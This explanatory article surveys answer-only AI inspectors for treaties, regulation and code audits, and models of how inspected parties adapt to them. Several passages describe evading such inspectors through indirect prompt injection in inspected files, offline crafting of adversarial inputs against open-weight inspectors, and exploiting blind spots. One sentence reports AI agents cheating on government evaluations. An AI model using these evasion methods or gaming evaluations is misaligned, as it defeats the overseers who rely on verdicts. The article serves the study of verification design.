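# How Inspected Parties Adapt to a Known AI Inspector

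## Answer-only AI inspectors and the parties who can study them

An answer-only AI inspector is an AI model that examines a party's private material and reports whether that party broke agreed rules, without disclosing the material. The inspected party may be a state, company or person. The inspector's verdict is a short answer, such as "violation" or "no violation", given without reasons. Researchers have proposed such inspectors for AI treaties between rival governments, for regulators who audit companies, and for scientific publishers who want to check code that its owners will not release.

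The proposals address an old problem in arms control. Two rivals might both gain from a limit, but neither will keep it without knowing whether the other does, and the evidence that would show this is usually what each most wants to hide. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, give the example of a rule that, before deploying an advanced model at scale, developers must test how far it widens access to weapons of mass destruction. Checking such a rule means establishing which models, data and code a developer used, all of which a rival would like to steal. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists fear of spies and saboteurs as the first objection to expect from the owners of AI chips.

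Nuclear inspectors faced the same difficulty with warheads. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points to two devices, CIVET and TRIS, that analyze secret radiation readings inside a closed system and show inspectors only "go" or "no go". Checking a radiation reading is a narrow task, but rules about AI often depend on meaning, such as what customers used a model for, what kind of data it was trained on, or whether a program does what its owner declared. Human inspectors could judge these things, but they would leave knowing whatever they had seen. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore suggest that rival states jointly build an AI system to do the sensitive work and output only a harmless result.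 They say the idea's viability depends on whether such a system can withstand adversaries.

### A language model as the trusted third party

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) generalized the idea in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* and named it the trusted capable model environment. Cryptography already lets parties who distrust each other compute a joint result without pooling their data, and a zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement about hidden data is true while revealing nothing else about the data. Those methods require the question to be stated as exact mathematics, whereas a language model can take a question in ordinary language, such as "Does this company endanger its customers' data?"

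In one of their examples, a regulator wants to check whether a business keeps its promises about data protection, but the business doesn't want to reveal its secrets. The two sides agree on the model, the exact prompt, and the permitted inputs and outputs. The model then reads the company's code and database and can answer only YES or NO. The arrangement works as a trusted third party if the model keeps no memory between uses, all its inputs and outputs pass through fixed, checkable channels, and it is honest and good enough at the task.

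That last condition is the least certain. Shumailov and colleagues concede that their guarantees are heuristic, whereas a cryptographic protocol comes with a proof. They asked Gemini-1.5-Flash, a lightweight model now long out of date, to check colorings of a thousand small random graphs. A coloring is valid if no two neighboring points share a color. The model recognized only 14% of the valid colorings, and 17% of the colorings it approved were invalid. Newer models are far stronger, but the parties still have to measure competence task by task.

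The business and the regulator also need the model to stay the same after they examine it. The business needs to know that the inspector leaks nothing and carries no hidden instruction to find fault, and the regulator needs to know that nobody has trained it to be lenient. Either can check this beforehand, but the check is useless if the other side can then swap the model. They therefore rely on a trusted execution environment, a sealed region of a processor that the machine's owner cannot look into and that signs a fingerprint of the program inside it. The fingerprint shows that the program now running is the one both sides examined. Shumailov and colleagues note that a full check of this kind in effect restricts the parties to open models, whose weights (the learned numbers that fix a model's behavior) are public. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*,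 have since built a working version with open models of seven to nine billion parameters, in which each party can confirm from a signed fingerprint of the weights which model ran. They assume an attacker who knows the defense, but the attacks they describe try to extract secrets from the model rather than push it toward a wrong verdict.

The openness that makes the inspector acceptable also helps a dishonest party cheat. Shumailov and colleagues list this as a limitation, warning that open models would allow "efficient offline construction of adversarial examples". An inspected party with its own copy can privately test material on it as often as it likes before the real inspection, then submit only what passed. An adaptive party is one that changes its conduct or its data based on what it knows about the inspector. Whether rivals could rely on answer-only inspection depends largely on how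 much such a party gains, and whether secrecy, surprise or a change of inspector would remove that gain.

### How a verdict goes wrong

A *miss* is a real violation that the inspector passes, such as when a company stores passwords in plain text and the verdict is "no violation". A *false alarm* is lawful conduct that the inspector reports as a violation, such as when it mistakes a file of dummy passwords made for testing for real ones. A *blind spot* is a class of violations that a given inspector reliably misses, such as those whose only evidence is in scanned images it never opens. Blind spots are more dangerous than scattered misses, which nobody can plan around, because a party that finds a blind spot can use it repeatedly.

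An AI inspector can make errors even when no one is trying to deceive it. One cause is *distribution shift*, a difference between the material an inspector examines in use and the material on which its makers trained or tested it. An inspector that did well on recent research code may do poorly on a bank's forty-year-old payment system. Incentives can also cause errors. According to *Goodhart's law*, a measure stops working well once people have reason to aim at it. If an inspector treats the presence of test files as a sign that software works, developers will supply test files whether or not it does. CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, now reviews transcripts of its evaluations because AI agents can cheat on them and score well without the skill being tested.

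An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a model misjudges it, though a person would see no relevant change. The textbook case is a photograph with a few pixels adjusted so that an image classifier names the wrong animal. How easily a party can construct one depends on its access to the model. A party with *full knowledge* of the model, including its weights, can calculate which small change to an input would move the answer furthest. One with *access to answers only* has to submit inputs and observe the results, much as a taxpayer might learn from successive audits what draws attention.

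### Agentic Witnessing

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes an inspector of this kind in detail, including its messages and signatures. The Prover is the inspected party and owns the private files. The Verifier wants to know something about those files. The Auditor, which is the inspector, reads them and answers the Verifier's questions. In the running example, a scientific publisher wants to know whether authors' unreleased code does what their paper describes.

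The Prover opens an inspection by signing a ticket that caps the number of questions (forty in the example) and the Auditor's file requests per question (fifty). It then starts the Auditor in a trusted execution environment. The Auditor's full source code is public, and the hardware's signed fingerprint lets both sides confirm that the Auditor is running that code. Next the Prover computes a hash of every file, a short string that changes if the file changes, and signs the list of hashes. If the Auditor later receives a file that does not match its hash, it aborts the audit.

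The Verifier, a language-model agent, breaks a broad question into narrow ones and puts them to the Auditor one at a time. The Auditor can list, search and read files. It returns true, false, unsure or error, and a hard-coded filter blocks anything else. The cap on questions limits how much information these one-word answers can reveal in total, which Rowstron calculates to be at most about 80 bits per session. Every file request and answer enters a hash chain, a running record in which each new fingerprint depends on the one before, so nobody can alter an earlier entry without being detected. The Prover and the Auditor both sign the chain.

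Some of this favors a party that wants to adapt. At the end of a session, the Auditor writes out its full reasoning and encrypts it so that only the Prover can read it. Rowstron intends this as evidence for the Prover in a later dispute, but it also shows the Prover how the Auditor reached each answer, while the Verifier sees only the verdicts. In the prototype, the Auditor sends what it reads to a commercial model outside the secure hardware, and the Prover chooses the model and supplies the account key. The public code then includes the prompts and surrounding software but not the weights of the model that does the judging. An alternative mode runs a small open model entirely inside the hardware. That would give both sides a fixed inspector, with some loss of quality, and would give the Prover full knowledge of it.

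### The test on 21 code repositories

Rowstron tested the system on 21 public repositories that accompany computer science papers, treating the code as private and using Gemini 3 Pro Preview as the model. When given the matching papers, the Verifier concluded that 18 of the repositories implemented their papers, and found good evidence that the code in 19 had produced the published results. Rowstron inspected the five answers that fell short of the expected yes and thought the objections were correct. For example, one repository lacked the operating-system changes described in its paper, and another contained a simulation but none of the phone software.

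As a control, Rowstron repeated the audits with a wrong paper, picked at random from the same set. All 42 answers to these two questions were "no".

Three vaguer questions got less consistent answers, which suggests that the wording of a rule matters as much as the model that applies it. They asked whether the code seemed complete and tested, whether it was of production or prototype quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. Between the two runs, 18 of the 63 answers changed, even though the code was identical and none of these questions mentions the paper. Rowstron reads the changed answers as borderline cases, which is plausible, but the verdict on a treaty partner near the border would then depend partly on chance.

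For a second opinion, Rowstron gave Google's coding assistant, Gemini CLI, full access to the code and the papers. It agreed with all of the Auditor's answers about whether the code matched the paper and disagreed with 11 of the others. The Auditor had judged the code in the StreamBox repository complete, but Gemini CLI reported source files with no working logic. In the Apparate repository, Gemini CLI located documentation that the Auditor had declared absent. If Gemini CLI was right, the Auditor missed a problem in StreamBox and raised a false alarm about Apparate. Both systems used the same Gemini model, so they probably make some of the same mistakes, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

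An accidental mismatch provides better evidence that the Auditor can detect small discrepancies, because it was much harder to catch than a random wrong paper. An early draft of the paper described limits on the number of questions, but Rowstron had not yet programmed those limits. When the system audited its own code against the draft, it concluded that the code only partially implemented the design and identified the missing limits.

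These results measure the inspector's skill only when nobody is trying to mislead it. The researchers behind the 21 repositories had not prepared their code for an AI inspector and had no reason to mislead one, and nobody in the experiment played a Prover with something to hide. Rowstron also emulated the secure hardware on an ordinary processor.

### Manipulation through the inspected files

The Prover in this design only serves files and never converses with the Auditor, but the files can still contain text that the model may take for an instruction, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. Rowstron concedes that the Auditor cannot avoid reading such text because it has to read the files, and that the Prover may get an undeserved clean verdict.

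The design uses the signed record as its fallback against planted text. Such text must be in place before the Prover hashes the files, it can influence only an Auditor that reads it, and everything the Auditor reads is recorded in the chain. A cheating Prover therefore leaves signed evidence against itself, which Rowstron likens to a "Sword of Damocles". Formal verification of the protocol confirmed that whenever the Verifier is satisfied, the record contains everything the Auditor read, but this doesn't guarantee that the Auditor's verdict is correct.

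How well the record deters manipulation depends on who can force its disclosure. The Prover keeps the full record and has to show it only when compelled, which Rowstron imagines happening through courts and contracts. A regulator can order a company to open its files, but a state cannot compel a rival state in the same way. Someone must also suspect manipulation before demanding the record, and a clean verdict gives little reason for suspicion. Rowstron suggests that the Verifier ask the model whether the files contain signs of injection, but the injected text may have influenced the model that answers. Even when disclosed, the record can expose only manipulation that is recognizable in the files. If a party arranges a real violation to fall within the inspector's blind spot, the signed record will contain only ordinary-looking files.

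### Inspectors between rival states

Cankaya considers the harder case where both sides are governments with the best hackers in the world. Such governments would not trust a commercial vendor's sealed processor, so the MIRI architecture omits it and uses Agentic Witnessing only as a model for the software.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) works out the monitoring half of the system, in which devices on a data center's network cables compute hashes of the traffic and send only those to the verifying state. The operator keeps the data, and each hash serves as a commitment that exposes any later substitution. The verifying state later picks hashes at random, and the operator must feed the matching data into an isolated group of computers on site. That group has at least three sets of machines, including one trusted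 by the operator, one trusted by the verifying state and one from a third party, which all rerun the recorded work. Inspector agents judge whether the work broke a rule, and a verdict leaves the group only if the machines agree.

The argument for deterrence is that a secret violator, unlike an open enemy who can attack as often as it likes, loses everything the first time an inspection catches it. Cankaya grants that attackers can rehearse on replicas of the whole setup and use only methods that have proved reliable, but replies that they would still have to defeat every layer at every attempt. One of those layers, the comparison between machines, is weaker than it looks. It exposes a tampered computer, but three untampered computers running the same inspector have the same blind spots and will agree on the same wrong verdict.

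The provision for screening old records again with newer software is more promising against an adaptive party. The commitments have already fixed the data by then, so an operator who studies the new inspector learns its weaknesses too late to exploit them in those records. A violator would have to predict those weaknesses before committing to the data.

If false alarms from technical mismatches are common, a cheating party can pass off a detected violation as a malfunction. If the verifying state treats every mismatch as a breach, the agreement collapses. Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of escalating disclosures that ends in a finding of error or malice, but does not specify the procedure.

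Cankaya lists the adversarial robustness of the inspector agents first among the open research questions for the inspection software. The agents need a sufficient chance of detection, few false alarms, and enough resistance to prompt injection, but they do not have to be perfect. Cankaya also leaves open whether inspectors will benefit from the same advances that make the systems they inspect more capable.

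## Models of how parties respond to a published classifier

A classifier is a rule that sorts cases into classes. An answer-only inspector is a classifier with two classes, "violation" and "no violation". Parties who know the rule and care about its result may adapt to it, so researchers have modeled classification as a game between a designer, who chooses the rule, and the parties it judges. They use these models to work out how a rational party would respond to a published inspector, and how a designer who expects that response should choose the rule.

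### The order of moves

Early models dealt with spam filters. A simple filter adds up the evidence from each word of an email and blocks the email if the total score passes a threshold. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) assigns a penalty to every change the spammer makes to a message, because changes can make a sales pitch less effective. The spammer looks for the set of changes with the smallest combined penalty that brings the score under the threshold, and makes them only if that penalty is less than the value of getting through. A designer who knows the penalties can predict these changes and build a filter that allows for them. In the paper's experiments, such a filter could do far better than an ordinary one.

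The spammer in that game assumes the filter is an ordinary one, so the designer moves last. Publishing an inspector lets the inspected party move last instead. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) models this order, with the designer committing to a model and disclosing it before email senders respond. The designer predicts how senders would react to each possible model and picks the one that does best after the reaction. Brückner and Scheffer also considered having both sides choose at the same time, but that approach protects the designer only if the opponent learns nothing about the model beforehand, and spammers can probe a filter by experiment. Full disclosure is a pessimistic assumption for spam, since email providers don't publish their filters, but it is accurate for an inspector whose weights both sides have examined.

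Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, gave the theory its general form. Their opening example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, which predicts success in school until parents hear of it and fill the attic with unread books. The game has four ingredients:

- a population of parties, each with features x (everything the classifier can take into account);
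- a true classification h(x), which the designer wants to match;
- a cost c(x, x′) that a party pays to change its features from x to x′;
- a published classifier f.

Each party then makes its *best response*, moving to whichever x′ gives the largest value of f(x′) − c(x, x′), the benefit of the verdict minus the cost of the change. A party stays where it is if it already passes or if the cost of passing exceeds the benefit. The designer's score is the share of parties whose verdict after any move matches their true classification before it. Dalvi and colleagues let only malicious senders change anything. In this model honest parties can also move, and a classifier built to stop cheats may force them to.

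### A worked example

Suppose an inspector gives each party a compliance score from 0 to 1, and a party complies if its unaltered score is at least 0.5. Passing is worth 1 to every party, and raising a score costs 5 per unit, so no party will raise its score by more than 0.2.

If the designer publishes the obvious threshold of 0.5, violators with scores from 0.3 upward raise them to 0.5 and pass. Raising the threshold to 0.7 stops all violators, since even one just below 0.5 would have to spend more than 1, the value of passing, to reach it. But compliant parties with scores between 0.5 and 0.7 now have to raise their scores too. One at 0.6 spends 0.5, and one at 0.5 spends the full value of passing.

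The table follows several thresholds through, with parties spread evenly over the scale. The middle columns give shares of all parties.

| Published threshold | Violators who pass | Compliant parties who fail | Average cost of passing for a compliant party |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0% | 0 |
| 0.6 | 10% | 0% | 0.05 |
| 0.7 | 0% | 0% | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0% | 10% | 0.45 |

The last column is what Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, call the *social burden*: the average minimum that truly qualified parties would have to spend to pass, whether or not they do. They prove that any threshold more accurate than the naive one also carries a higher social burden. A designer can therefore choose any threshold between the naive one (0.5 here) and the most accurate one (0.7), but raising it above 0.7 makes both accuracy and burden worse.

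Milli and colleagues think the best threshold usually lies between the two ends of the range. In the example, raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 removes half the misses and imposes a quarter of the burden of removing them all. They also suggest starting low and raising the threshold as knowledge of the classifier spreads, because parties need time to learn how to game it. Self-published romance authors, for instance, traded tips in private chat groups on gaming Amazon's book recommendations.

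The burden falls entirely on compliant parties near the line. Milli and colleagues examined 301,536 American credit scores and found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. Under an assumed cost for each extra point, every increase in the threshold widened the gap in burden between the two groups. An inspector could do the same to an honest laboratory that keeps untidy records. (A later section takes up measured burdens on honest parties.)

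### What the features cost to fake

A threshold can separate violators from honest parties only if looking more compliant takes more effort. Milli and colleagues assume that moving to features that indicate a higher likelihood of true compliance always takes effort, and that larger moves take more. This assumption fails when a blind spot in the classifier lets a violator raise its score from 0.1 to 0.9 with almost no effort. No threshold will then catch that violator without also failing most honest parties, so the designer has to change what the score measures.

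Hardt and colleagues give a reason to choose features partly by how hard they are to fake. They study cases where the cost of moving to a new state is the cost of that state minus credit for what the party already has, just as someone filling a bookshelf pays only for the books they lack. In these cases, the best classifier sets a threshold on the cost of the party's state. A feature that predicts violations well but takes no effort to change adds nothing once parties know about it, so a weaker predictor that is hard to fake may be more useful. For example, a spammer can easily reword a message, but removing the link to malicious software defeats the purpose of sending it. By the same logic, an AI inspector would do better to rely on evidence such as electricity use, if that is hard to disguise, than on how a laboratory describes its projects.

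They tested the method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, using estimated costs for each change a spammer might make. It outperformed a standard classifier even when spammers gamed only a little and the cost estimates were substantially wrong. However, the spammers' responses were simulated from the model, so the test supports the mathematics more than the assumption that parties behave this way.

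For this class of costs, a designer can compute a nearly optimal classifier from a reasonable number of labeled examples. For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the optimum is intractable in the worst case (NP-hard). *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that it is hard to find even a locally optimal classifier, roughly one that no small adjustment would improve.

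Parties face hard computations too. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) proves that calculating a best response can take exponentially many queries. This worst-case result is weak evidence about typical cases, and a party doesn't need to find the easiest way to pass if it can manage an adequate one.

Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, compared advice from language models with the theoretical best response to a classifier. They simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings, including hiring and loan applications, and asked three OpenAI models how each person should divide their effort among the features they could change. On average, the advice raised scores about as much as the theoretical response did, and GPT-5's advice raised them more in two settings. This was possible because the theoretical response relied on a simplified approximation of the classifier.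 The language models weren't given the classifier, which suggests that hiding a classifier may not protect it. But the settings had only two to five adjustable features, most with an obvious direction of improvement, so the results may not carry over to finding a blind spot in an inspector that reads whole code repositories.

### Gaming, improvement and Goodhart's law

In the models described so far, a party that raises its score changes only its appearance. Researchers call this *gaming* and distinguish it from *improvement*, in which the party changes the quality that the score is meant to measure. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the two with a student who cheats on an exam and one who studies for it.

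The distinction can reverse the advice to a designer. Suppose that parties in the worked example can raise their scores only by fixing real problems. Violators who score between 0.3 and 0.5 would then comply to reach a threshold of 0.5, so passing them would no longer be an error. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would only burden honest parties and discourage violators from reforming. Publishing the rule produces the improvement, since parties cannot aim at a standard they don't know.

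Most real inspections will involve both genuine improvement and gaming. In their hiring example, Xie and colleagues treat education and computer skills as causal features, which change how qualified an applicant is, and previous salary and self-reported years of coding as non-causal ones. They assume that genuine improvement takes more effort than gaming, which is also plausible for AI rules. Rewriting a log is easier than forgoing training the model it describes. A designer who wants publication to do good has to find evidence for which complying is the easiest way to pass.

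Gaming is only one of the ways in which a measure can fail once people rely on it. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), separate four:

- **Regressional.** A score combines the truth with noise, so the parties with the best scores are partly the luckiest, even when nobody has tried to influence anything.
- **Extremal.** A relation that holds over the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. The number of safety tests might indicate care among laboratories that run dozens, and nothing at all about one that runs a million.
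- **Causal.** The measure and the goal occur together, but raising the measure does not produce the goal. Test files written only to satisfy an inspector are a case of this.
- **Adversarial.** Someone with a different goal knows the measure and exploits it.

Strategic classification deals mainly with the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, in which parties usually succeed by changing features that the classifier measures but that do not cause the outcome it predicts. The regressional and extremal variants can occur even when every party is honest, so a drop in an inspector's accuracy after publication is, by itself, weak evidence of cheating.

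### Retraining on data that the classifier has changed

A classifier can also reduce its own accuracy when nobody is trying to manipulate it. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, give the example of a navigation system that recommends the fastest road after a concert. So many drivers follow the recommendation that the road becomes jammed.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes such cases in a common framework. Its central concept is the *distribution map* D(θ), the data that would appear after a designer deployed the model θ. Ordinary machine learning assumes that D(θ) is the same for every θ. Strategic classification is the special case in which D(θ) is the original population after each party has made its best response to θ. The designer's goal is to minimize the *performative risk*, the average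 error of θ on the data that results from deploying it.

Designers rarely know the distribution map, so they usually retrain: deploy a model, collect the data that result, fit a new model to those data, deploy it, and so on. A model is *performatively stable* if retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved a condition under which the process settles on one, using three quantities:

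- ε, the sensitivity of the parties, is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's parameters.
- β, the smoothness of the loss (the measure of error used in training), limits how abruptly its slope can change as the data or the parameters change.
- γ, the strong convexity of the loss, is how sharply it curves upward around its minimum, and so how firmly the data determine the best model.

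Retraining any two models once leaves them at most εβ/γ times as far apart as they were before. If that factor is below 1, repeated retraining converges on a single stable model. At a factor of one half, for instance, ten rounds shrink the distance to that model about a thousandfold. If the factor is 1 or more, retraining may never converge.

Their simplest counterexample is easy to restate as an inspection problem. Suppose an inspector divides its attention between two sites, and violators always use the site that gets less. A designer who retrains only on the latest round moves all the attention to the site the violators just used. The violators switch to the other site, the designer follows, and the cycle repeats forever.

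Even when retraining settles, the resulting model may be poor. In the compliance example, suppose the designer starts with a threshold of 0.5, retrains in steps of 0.01, and always learns afterward who really complied. Violators from 0.3 upward have raised their scores to exactly 0.5, so the designer moves the threshold to 0.51 to exclude them, and they follow. Each step also forces more compliant parties to raise their scores to the new threshold, where they have the same score as the violators. At 0.6 the two groups are equal in size, with violators who started between 0.4 and 0.5 and compliant parties who started between 0.5 and 0.6. Excluding everyone at the threshold would now cause as many false alarms as it would prevent misses, so retraining stops, and the stable threshold lets through violators who make up one in ten of all parties.

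A threshold of 0.7 would also be stable and would make no errors, but this designer never reaches it. Milli and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about costs, the stable thresholds form an interval that ends at the most accurate one. That threshold imposes a greater burden, so a designer might prefer to stop earlier, but retraining stops at 0.6 without anyone having weighed accuracy against burden.

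Checking whether a model is stable is fairly easy because it requires only the data produced under that model. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that certifying a model as the best is much harder, since the designer must know how parties would have responded to every alternative. Perdomo and colleagues show that, for suitable losses, the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to ε. This is reassuring when parties barely respond (small ε), but much less so for an inspector whose subjects have strong reasons to respond.

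### Stable mixtures of models

The 2020 guarantee covers a narrow range of cases. Farina and Perdomo (2026) explain in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that when parties respond strongly, a single stable model may not exist or may be intractable to find. Abrupt responses are also common when a decision depends on a cutoff, as a pass-or-fail verdict does.

Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by letting the designer use a *mixture*, a set of models from which each deployment draws one at random. A mixture is stable if no single model would have had a lower average error on the data that the mixture's models jointly produce. They construct stable mixtures with *no-regret* algorithms, which update a model round by round so that its average error approaches that of the best fixed model chosen in hindsight. They prove that if the designer keeps every model such an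 algorithm has deployed and draws from them with equal probability, the mixture is stable to within the algorithm's average regret.

The result holds for any response by the parties, however abrupt, because no-regret guarantees apply even against an opponent who sees each model before choosing the data used to judge it. Random variation in the samples averages out. Ordinary methods have these guarantees, including gradient descent and a form of retraining that uses all past data instead of only the latest batch.

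In the two-site example, retraining on the full history ends the cycle, and the inspector's attention settles near an even split. This is the best the designer can do in that game, but violators still always use whichever site gets slightly less attention, and violations don't become easy to catch.

Farina and Perdomo assume that parties respond to the particular model drawn, as a student responds to the prediction a school has made, so the mixture does not depend on surprising them. The theory of random inspection covers the different case of an inspected party that knows only the pool and must prepare before the draw.

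Reaching stability can also take many deployments. For a general convex loss (one with no false minima to get stuck in), the instability of a mixture built by gradient descent falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of deployments, so cutting instability tenfold takes a hundred times as many deployments. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduced the number needed to roughly d × log(1/δ), where d is the number of adjustable parameters and δ is the instability the designer will tolerate. They also proved that, when δ is small, no method can do much better in the worst case. If parties respond weakly enough that εβ/γ is at most 1, the designer can average the parameters of the resulting mixture to get a single stable model.

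These figures are practical for a company that can update a small model every week. With ten adjustable settings and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 50 deployments, ignoring constants. Rivals who inspected each other once a year would need about 50 years for that many. If the designer retrained all the weights of an open language model, d would be in the billions, and the loss would not be convex. The theory could at most guide the adjustment of a few settings around a fixed inspector, such as its threshold or the weight it gives to different kinds of evidence.

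### States and laboratories as inspected parties

The models come from work on spam filtering, lending and school admissions. In those settings a designer can estimate how hard it is for a party to change what the classifier measures, judges a great many parties, and usually finds out later who deserved to pass. Inspections of states or AI laboratories may differ in all three respects.

Setting the right threshold requires knowing how much parties can and will raise their scores. The threshold of 0.7 is right only if they will raise them by 0.2 and no more. If passing is worth 3 to a state instead of 1, because a finding of violation would end a treaty or a weapons program, the state will raise its score by up to 0.6. Even the maximum threshold of 1 then lets violators who start at 0.4 or higher pass, so no threshold on this scale separates all violators from compliant parties. Unequal resources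 are a problem even at lower stakes. If violators can raise their scores by 0.4 and compliant parties by only 0.2, a threshold of 0.9 keeps every violator out but also fails two-fifths of the compliant parties.

Designers can try to learn the possible manipulations from experience, and Cohen and colleagues calculated how much harder this makes learning. They represent the manipulations as a network in which each party can move to at most k other positions. If the designer sees each party's features before any manipulation, the number of mistakes made while learning grows with the logarithm of k. If the designer sees them only afterward, it grows roughly with k itself. For a thousand possible changes, these factors are about 10 and 1,000. An inspector that reads files a party has prepared for it faces the second, harder case. When the network is unknown, the designer must start from a list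 of candidate networks that includes the true one, or at least a good approximation, but the list will not cover manipulations that nobody has thought of.

A designer who minimizes average error over thousands of loan applicants can accept a few bad loans, but a treaty may have only two or three parties, and a single miss could defeat its purpose. Brückner and Scheffer treat all senders of email as one large player, but that player responds only to the current model. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that the basic form of performative prediction also has no memory, so the population reacts to each model as if it were the first. A state can plan further ahead. It might behave well for several rounds so that the retrained inspector becomes less likely to flag the kind of activity the state intends to hide. Farina and Perdomo extend their guarantee to data that depend on the whole history of deployed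 models, but a stable mixture is still guaranteed only to fit the data the parties chose to produce.

In most of these games the designer also chooses the classifier alone, whereas rival states would have to agree on one. A state that expects to comply will object to any strict threshold its rival proposes because of the social burden, and a state that plans to cheat can make an identical objection.

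Cohen and colleagues assume that the designer learns after each round whether the party deserved to pass. Lenders learn this after a delay. The credit data that Milli and colleagues used record whether a borrower fell at least 90 days behind on a payment during the following 18 to 24 months. A successful violation of an AI agreement may leave no such record. Defectors, leaks or the rescreening of old records that Cankaya proposes might expose some violations, but probably the clumsier ones, so an inspector retrained on them would learn most about the least concerning violators.

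Without outside evidence, the designer can learn only from the inspector's verdicts. In the compliance example, the records would then list the violators who reach 0.5 as compliant. Retraining would leave the threshold at 0.5, and the records would show no errors even though a fifth of all parties were violators who had passed.

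## Theory of hiding the inspector or inspecting at random

In most of the models above, parties know the classifier before they respond to it, and violators may use that knowledge to pass. Theorists have reached opposite conclusions about whether hiding the classifier helps, largely because they study different kinds of hiding. A designer can keep the whole classifier secret, publish several classifiers and conceal which one will apply, or publish everything except the time of the inspection.

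### Uncertainty about what will count

The argument for secrecy is familiar from school exams, where students who knew the questions in advance would study only those instead of the whole syllabus. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who wanted the content of civil service tests to be unpredictable. They also cite a call for more randomness in the assessment of English hospitals, which had learned to game published performance indicators.

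Ederer and colleagues model an employer who wants a worker to divide effort between two tasks. The worker finds one task easier, but the employer doesn't know which. Pay rises in proportion to measured performance on each task. They prove that if the worker knows the pay rates in advance, no such contract, or menu of such contracts, will get both types of worker to put effort into both tasks.

The employer can sometimes do better by publishing two pay formulas that favor different tasks and committing to choose between them at random with equal probability. The worker must decide how to spend effort without knowing which formula will apply. A worker who dislikes risk will hedge by working on both tasks, and will hedge more if the two formulas differ more.

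The worker now bears more risk, though, so the employer has to pay higher wages to compensate. Ederer and colleagues prove that a published contract is better if the worker has no private preference between the tasks, minds risk too little to hedge, or adds too little value by balancing the tasks. Randomization is most likely to be better when the worker's preference is weak, the worker strongly dislikes risk, and the employer measures performance accurately.

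An inspector might similarly choose at random whether to read a laboratory's training records or its deployment records. A laboratory that fears a bad verdict will keep both in order if it can't tell which the inspector will read. A laboratory that is willing to gamble, or that finds one set much easier to falsify, may not. The designer of this scheme publishes both possibilities and their odds and hides only which one is drawn, so the result doesn't support hiding everything.

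Partial disclosure can also make a classifier more accurate. In an example from *Bayesian Strategic Classification*, two-thirds of the parties are qualified. Passing gives a party a utility of 1, and an unqualified party loses 0.75 by imitating a qualified one. If the designer publishes a classifier that passes only parties who look qualified, every unqualified party imitates and passes, so a third of the verdicts are wrong. Suppose instead that the designer uses the same classifier but reveals only that it is either this one or one that passes only parties who look unqualified. If parties think the two are equally likely, imitation doesn't improve their chances, so nobody imitates and every verdict is correct. But this works only as long as parties believe the designer might use the second, absurd classifier, and they could stop believing that after seeing a few verdicts.

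*Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) studies a version in which the designer publishes a set of classifiers and parties know that one of them will apply, but not which one or with what odds. The designer has to learn both which set to publish and which classifier to use.

### The price of opacity

Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) study complete secrecy in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*. Parties have to guess the classifier from other people's results, as loan applicants do when they hear who was approved. The designer uses a classifier built to stay accurate when parties know it and respond to it. The *price of opacity* is the error rate when parties respond to their guess, minus the error rate when they respond to the published classifier.

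The earlier compliance example shows how hiding the threshold can cause errors. Scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, parties with 0.5 or more comply, and no party will raise its score by more than 0.2. Publishing a threshold of 0.7 led to no errors, because compliant parties knew how far to raise their scores. Suppose instead that the designer hides the threshold and everyone guesses 0.65. Compliant parties below 0.65 raise their scores to that level and stop, while those between 0.65 and 0.7 think they already pass. Both groups fail, so a guess that is wrong by 0.05 causes false alarms for a fifth of all parties.

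Guessing too high does less damage. If everyone guesses 0.75, compliant parties below 0.55 give up, which causes false alarms for 5% of all parties. The others pass, but those between 0.55 and 0.75 spend more than they need to.

Secrecy can also improve accuracy. If the designer publishes a threshold of 0.5, violators who start at 0.3 or higher pass. If the designer hides the threshold and violators guess 0.45, they all fall short, while compliant parties pass without doing anything. The error rate drops from 20% to zero, so the price of opacity is negative.

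In all these cases, hiding the classifier can change a pass to a fail, but never the reverse. Ghalme and colleagues prove this for their model in general. A party that knows the classifier can do anything a guessing party would do, so knowledge never makes it harder to pass. Any additional errors are therefore false alarms. A designer who fears misses much more than false alarms might accept that, but an honest state that fails because it guessed wrong may leave the treaty.

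Ghalme and colleagues also prove that hiding a classifier increases its error whenever secrecy changes the verdicts of more than a fraction 2e of the parties, where e is the classifier's error rate when published. Secrecy can correct at most the fraction e of verdicts that were wrong, so it can help less when the published classifier is more accurate. If more than 2e of the verdicts change, more than e must be new errors, which outnumber the corrections.

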